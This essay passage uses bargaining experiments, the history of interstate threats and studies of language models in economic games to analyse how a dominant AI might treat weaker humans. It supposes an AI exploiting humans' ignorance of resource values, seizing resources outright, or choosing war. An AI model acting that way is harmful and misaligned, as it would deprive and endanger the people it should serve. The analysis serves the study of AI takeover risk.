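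Proself students thought recipients were less likely to accept the lower offers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of acceptance at 3.6, compared with 5.8 when a refusal would have destroyed everything. But a refusal would now have done them little harm. A proposer who offered 32 chips would keep 68 if the recipient accepted and 61 if the recipient refused. Both are more than the 54 that proself students kept when a refusal would have left them with nothing.

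Even these offers were far above zero, although a proposer who offered nothing, and was certain that the recipient would refuse, would still have kept 90 chips. The model therefore correctly predicts that offers fall but overestimates how far.

Proself students also took advantage of recipients who didn't know what the chips were worth. In another experiment, at Maastricht University, each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the recipient, so an equal division of the money required an offer of 67 chips. Proself students offered 58 chips if recipients knew this and 43 if they didn't. Prosocial students offered 59 and 56. An AI that understood the value of resources much better than humans could exploit humans in the same way, with offers that looked fair to them.

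### When a refusal does no damage at all

The experiment closest to the case of a dominant AI comes from Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?* They had 60 proposers and 60 recipients at Monash University divide 30 Australian dollars in pairs. A recipient who refused an offer got nothing, while the proposer got a fixed sum. Each proposer made an offer for each of six values of this sum, from $0 to $30.

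In the bargaining model, the sum corresponds to p − a, what the AI can expect from fighting. When the sum is the full $30, the proposer is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, so p = 1 and a = 0.

In that case, 33 of the 60 proposers offered nothing, as the model predicts for a selfish player. The other 27 offered an average of $7, almost a quarter of the money, although a refusal would have left them with all of it. When a refusal would have cost proposers everything, the 33 had offered only about $1 less on average than the other 27.

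The average offer across all 60 proposers was about a tenth of the money, but 33 of them offered nothing. The average is a poor guide to what humans could expect, because they would face a single opponent. If it behaved like a proposer picked at random, it would probably leave them nothing, though it might act like one of the other 27 and leave them far more than they needed to live.

The experiment also can't detect very small concessions. A billionth of $30 is far less than a cent, so someone willing to give up a billionth of everything to keep others alive could still give nothing here. The 33 proposers who gave nothing are therefore not evidence against Christiano's claim that people care a little about the weak. Their choices do show that many people will take everything on offer when the amount is small and the other person will survive without it.

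### Little power and no power

Nicholas and Rai's proposers also played a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. They gave more in this game than when the recipient could refuse but refusing could not hurt the proposer. A selfish proposer would give nothing in either game.

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) found the same pattern in a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as recipients lost power, but rose again when recipients had none. The researchers attribute the rise to proposers seeing the situation differently and feeling responsible for a completely helpless recipient. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes a similar finding by Van Dijk and Vermunt that people felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly in a dictator game than in an ultimatum game.

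If an AI reacted in this way, humans might do better to give up a nearly worthless right to refuse and rely on the AI's sense of responsibility. That would be reckless if their power to refuse had any real value. The bargaining model doesn't produce this reaction, and an AI would show it only if it had acquired something like the human norm. The recipients in the experiments didn't count on it. They preferred to have more power and expected to receive more if they had it.

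Players in dictator games can be quite generous, even though the recipient cannot reject their offer. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators gave away about 27% of their tokens, and about 37% after a game of luck had doubled their budget. Both figures are hundreds of times the 0.11% that the dominant AI in the earlier examples would concede.

However, the same paper notes that people gave less in earlier studies that made them feel entitled to the money. An AI would probably not receive its resources as a windfall, and might have built the factories and power plants itself. If it had learned human attitudes to sharing, it might also have learned to give less in such cases.

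### What the strong consider fair

Power can also affect what people consider a fair division. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, one member divided 100 points among the group and could keep up to 70, since each of the other three had to receive at least 10.

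In most groups, the other three could resist from the third round on. Each could put points into a common pot, and the more they put in, the better their chance of taking away everything the proposer had kept that round. They lost these points whether or not they succeeded, so each had a reason to let the others contribute. Gordon and Puurtinen varied how much the group had to contribute, and in some groups they made resistance impossible.

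After the game, they asked proposers and recipients how much it was fair for a proposer to keep.

| How hard it was to resist | Points the proposer kept | Fair amount, according to proposers | Fair amount, according to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Medium | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| Hard | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| Impossible | 49 | 45 | 32 |

Proposers who faced no resistance thought it fair to keep one and a half times as much as those who faced easy resistance. Recipients' views of what was fair changed much less. An AI sincerely committed to treating humans fairly could still leave them with less as they became weaker, if its idea of fairness shifted as these student proposers' did.

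Recipients also gained almost nothing from having a little power. Where resistance was hard, the 16 groups managed only five successful rejections in total, and proposers kept about as much as they did where resistance was impossible. Humans who could harm a dominant AI only by organizing billions of people would be in a similar position. But even proposers who faced no resistance kept about 49 points when they could have kept 70.

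The strong side can change its behavior without having stopped caring about others. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014), pairs of students in Zürich bargained online over who would do 300 simple additions. If the second player refused the proposed split, the pair had to do 600, and the experimenters varied who would do more of the extra work. In the 98 completed games, proposals changed with the balance of power, but the amount that players donated to the Red Cross did not.

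The largest human share likewise depends on bargaining power, but k, the share that the AI would give up to keep humans alive, doesn't have to. The players' donations suggest that something like k can stay the same when bargaining power changes. A stable k in an AI would help humans only if it were large enough to begin with.

### Whether the weak give in

The bargaining model also predicts that humans would almost always surrender to a dominant AI. Many people in the weaker position don't behave like that, at least when little money is at stake.

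Nicholas and Rai asked each recipient for the lowest offer they would accept. When a refusal cost the proposer nothing, 35 of the 60 recipients still insisted on getting something, and the average minimum was about $8. These recipients would have lost money by refusing a smaller offer, without hurting anyone else. Nicholas and Rai think the recipients wanted to express disapproval.

Refusals therefore became more common as the proposer grew stronger. If proposers and recipients had been paired at random, recipients would have refused roughly a third of offers when a refusal left both sides with nothing, and roughly two-thirds when it left the proposer with everything. By contrast, in the model of an AI that doesn't know what humans will accept, the probability of war fell from 50% to 0.25% as the AI became dominant.

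Other studies find more submission. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review, reports that recipients who see their position as weak are more likely to accept unfair offers. It also finds that recipients refuse unfair offers less often in the impunity game, where a refusal costs only the recipient, than in the ordinary ultimatum game. But some recipients who felt powerless and accepted grudgingly retaliated later.

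These refusals are limited evidence about humans and AI because the stakes are so different. A recipient who turns down $3 loses very little, but people whose families would die in a war would have much stronger reasons to accept a humiliating offer, as long as it left them enough to live on.

Many people also prefer not to be at someone else's mercy. Nicholas and Rai gave another 55 people a choice between taking $10 and entering the game as the recipient, with $30 to divide. When a refusal would leave the proposer with nothing, 39 entered, compared with only 15 when it would leave the proposer with everything. Their caution was sensible, since 34 of the 55 proposers in this version offered nothing when a refusal cost them nothing. Humans have a similar choice while they can still decide whether to build an AI that would become dominant, though no single person can make that choice for everyone.

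### Bargaining with a chance of war

In these games, both players know exactly what will follow a refusal. An experiment with 144 students at the University of Virginia made the outcome uncertain, as it would be in a war. One player demanded part of $10. The other could accept or propose a split of the $9 left after a $1 loss for delay. The first player then had to accept that split or fight. A fight cost each player $2, and a random draw gave the whole $9 to one of them. The first player's chance of winning was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and both players knew which.

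Fully rational players who cared only about money would never have fought. The first player would have demanded $1 when their chance of winning was lowest and $7 when it was highest, and the other would have agreed. The students' demands also increased with their chance of winning, but less steeply. About a quarter of the games ended in a fight, whether the two players were close in strength or far apart. In the second half of the sessions, fights were most common when the first player was strongest.

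The experimenters could reproduce much of this behavior by assuming that players make mistakes, especially when two options are worth nearly the same. If accepting an offer is worth u dollars to the first player and fighting is worth v, the probability of accepting is

e^(λu) / (e^(λu) + e^(λv)),

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. If u and v are equal, the player is as likely to fight as to accept. The students' choices fitted a λ of about 1.1. At that value, a player who gains $1 by accepting does so about 75% of the time, and a player who gains one cent does so only slightly more than half the time.

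The dominant AI in the earlier examples can gain at most 0.11% of everything from peace, or about one cent in a $10 game. A student with so little at stake would choose between peace and war almost at random. An AI would probably make far fewer mistakes, and 0.11% of everything is worth much more than a cent. But small miscalculations or other motives, which a model of perfect rationality leaves out, could still lead the AI to choose war.

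The effect of unequal power varies between experiments. In *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining* (Vollstädt, 2011), unequal power led players to reject each other's offers for longer, which wasted money. Asking players to consider the other side's perspective did not help. In a third experiment, players could agree to settle their dispute with a fair coin toss. This option reduced conflict even between players of very unequal strength, although theory predicted it would not.

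None of these experiments tested a player who was almost certain to win and could fight at almost no cost. In the Virginia experiment, the strongest player still had a 20% chance of losing, and conflict cost each player more than a fifth of the prize, so it is better evidence about an AI in Goldstein's middle range than about a dominant one.

### Threats by much stronger states

Disputes between states involve far higher stakes, and much weaker states often refuse to give in to threats from powerful ones. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that they refuse because a state that gives in may seem easy to push around, which invites further demands. A more powerful state can more easily make new demands later, so its target has more to fear from giving in.

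Suppose a powerful state demands 5% of its neighbor's land. If the neighbor expects three more demands of the same size after it concedes, it will expect to lose 20% in total, and it may prefer to fight even a war it will probably lose. The powerful state could ask for less or offer compensation. But it may not know how much its neighbor worries about its reputation, so it may ask for too much.

Finland's choice in 1939 fits this account. The Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and the lease of a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in return. Finland refused, lost the war that followed, and gave up more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded. But it inflicted heavy losses and remained independent.

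Humans would have as much reason as Finland did to expect further demands from a dominant AI. But a reputation for fighting would hardly deter it, so resisting the first demand would do little to prevent later ones.

*Cheap Threats* (Chamberlain 2016) ties weak states' resistance more directly to the stronger side's cost of conflict. Since the Cold War, the United States has been able to use force at relatively little human, political and financial cost, partly by relying on air power. Weak states believe that it will carry out its threats, but they doubt that it will keep fighting if the war becomes long and costly. Its willingness to start a low-cost war is weak evidence that it would continue a costly one. They therefore gamble, often unwisely, that they can outlast it. Chamberlain's cases include Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and Libya in 2011.

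In the basic bargaining model, a lower cost of conflict lets the stronger side demand more, and the weaker side concedes. Chamberlain's account suggests that the weaker side may refuse instead, because it takes the low cost as a sign that the stronger side lacks resolve. That would be a fatal mistake with a dominant AI, which would not need the resolve to endure a long war if it could finish one as easily as it started it.

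Humans might still see an AI take some limited action, such as shutting down a few power stations, and wrongly conclude that it was unwilling or unable to do more. As calculated earlier, humans and the dominant AI would reach no deal if humans put their own chance of winning above about 10%. Leaders who have watched weak countries outlast strong ones might well be that optimistic.

The historical record of threats is also biased. A state that expects to lose may concede before anyone threatens it publicly, and that success won't appear in a list of threats. The remaining cases involve the states most determined to resist, so threats may fail more often in the record than strength alone would suggest.

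States usually gain territory by seizing it rather than by threatening the state that holds it. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman, 2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory, and only 13 in which a publicly declared threat led a state to give territory up.

These counts cover states of all strengths and omit concessions that states made quietly. Still, they cast doubt on the ultimatum game as a model of how a dominant AI would behave. In the game, the proposer must make an offer that the recipient can accept or reject, but states that could take what they wanted rarely gave their victims that choice.

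A state that seizes territory has to consider how others will react, so it usually takes a limited area and hopes that the victim will accept the loss and that no other power will intervene. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, for example, led to sanctions from countries that had no claim to it. A dominant AI would have little to fear from the victim and no comparable outsiders to consider, unless it cared about aliens or about other AIs that might appear later. It could have the same preference for seizure without the reasons that keep most seizures small.

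### Language models as proposers

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have absorbed human norms about sharing. *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei et al., 2024) compared versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people in several economic games, including the ultimatum and dictator games. Where the chatbots differed from the typical person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. At least in a game, these models did not take everything from a recipient who could not refuse.

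Language models that reason at length before answering may be less generous than those that don't. Li and Shirado (2025) compared the two kinds in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In one game, each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the game doubled and divided equally among the players. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o contributed its points 96% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 20%. Li and Shirado tested models from several developers in six games, including the dictator game, and found that reasoning generally made them less cooperative. The reasoning models were also less willing to punish selfish players.

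This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that human text will make AIs kind to the weak, because a dominant AI would presumably think carefully before deciding what to do with humans. A model that shares only because sharing is the usual response in its training data may stop once it works out that it could keep more. However, the difference between 96% and 20% comes from a game about contributing to a group, where each player may worry that others will contribute nothing. The game does not measure how a reasoning model treats someone who cannot resist it.

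The reasoning models might also have treated the games as tests of skill, in which the correct answer was to maximize their own points. In that case, their choices wouldn't necessarily indicate greed, any more than playing to win at Monopoly does. The generosity of the ordinary models is just as hard to interpret, because the money was imaginary and useless to them, and their developers had trained them to be agreeable to people.

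The models in both studies are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and none of them could have taken anything by force. Human proposers in the laboratory at least gave up money they could have spent. To learn whether an AI would make a similar sacrifice, researchers would need to give it control of resources it needed for a goal of its own and let it believe that nobody could take them back.
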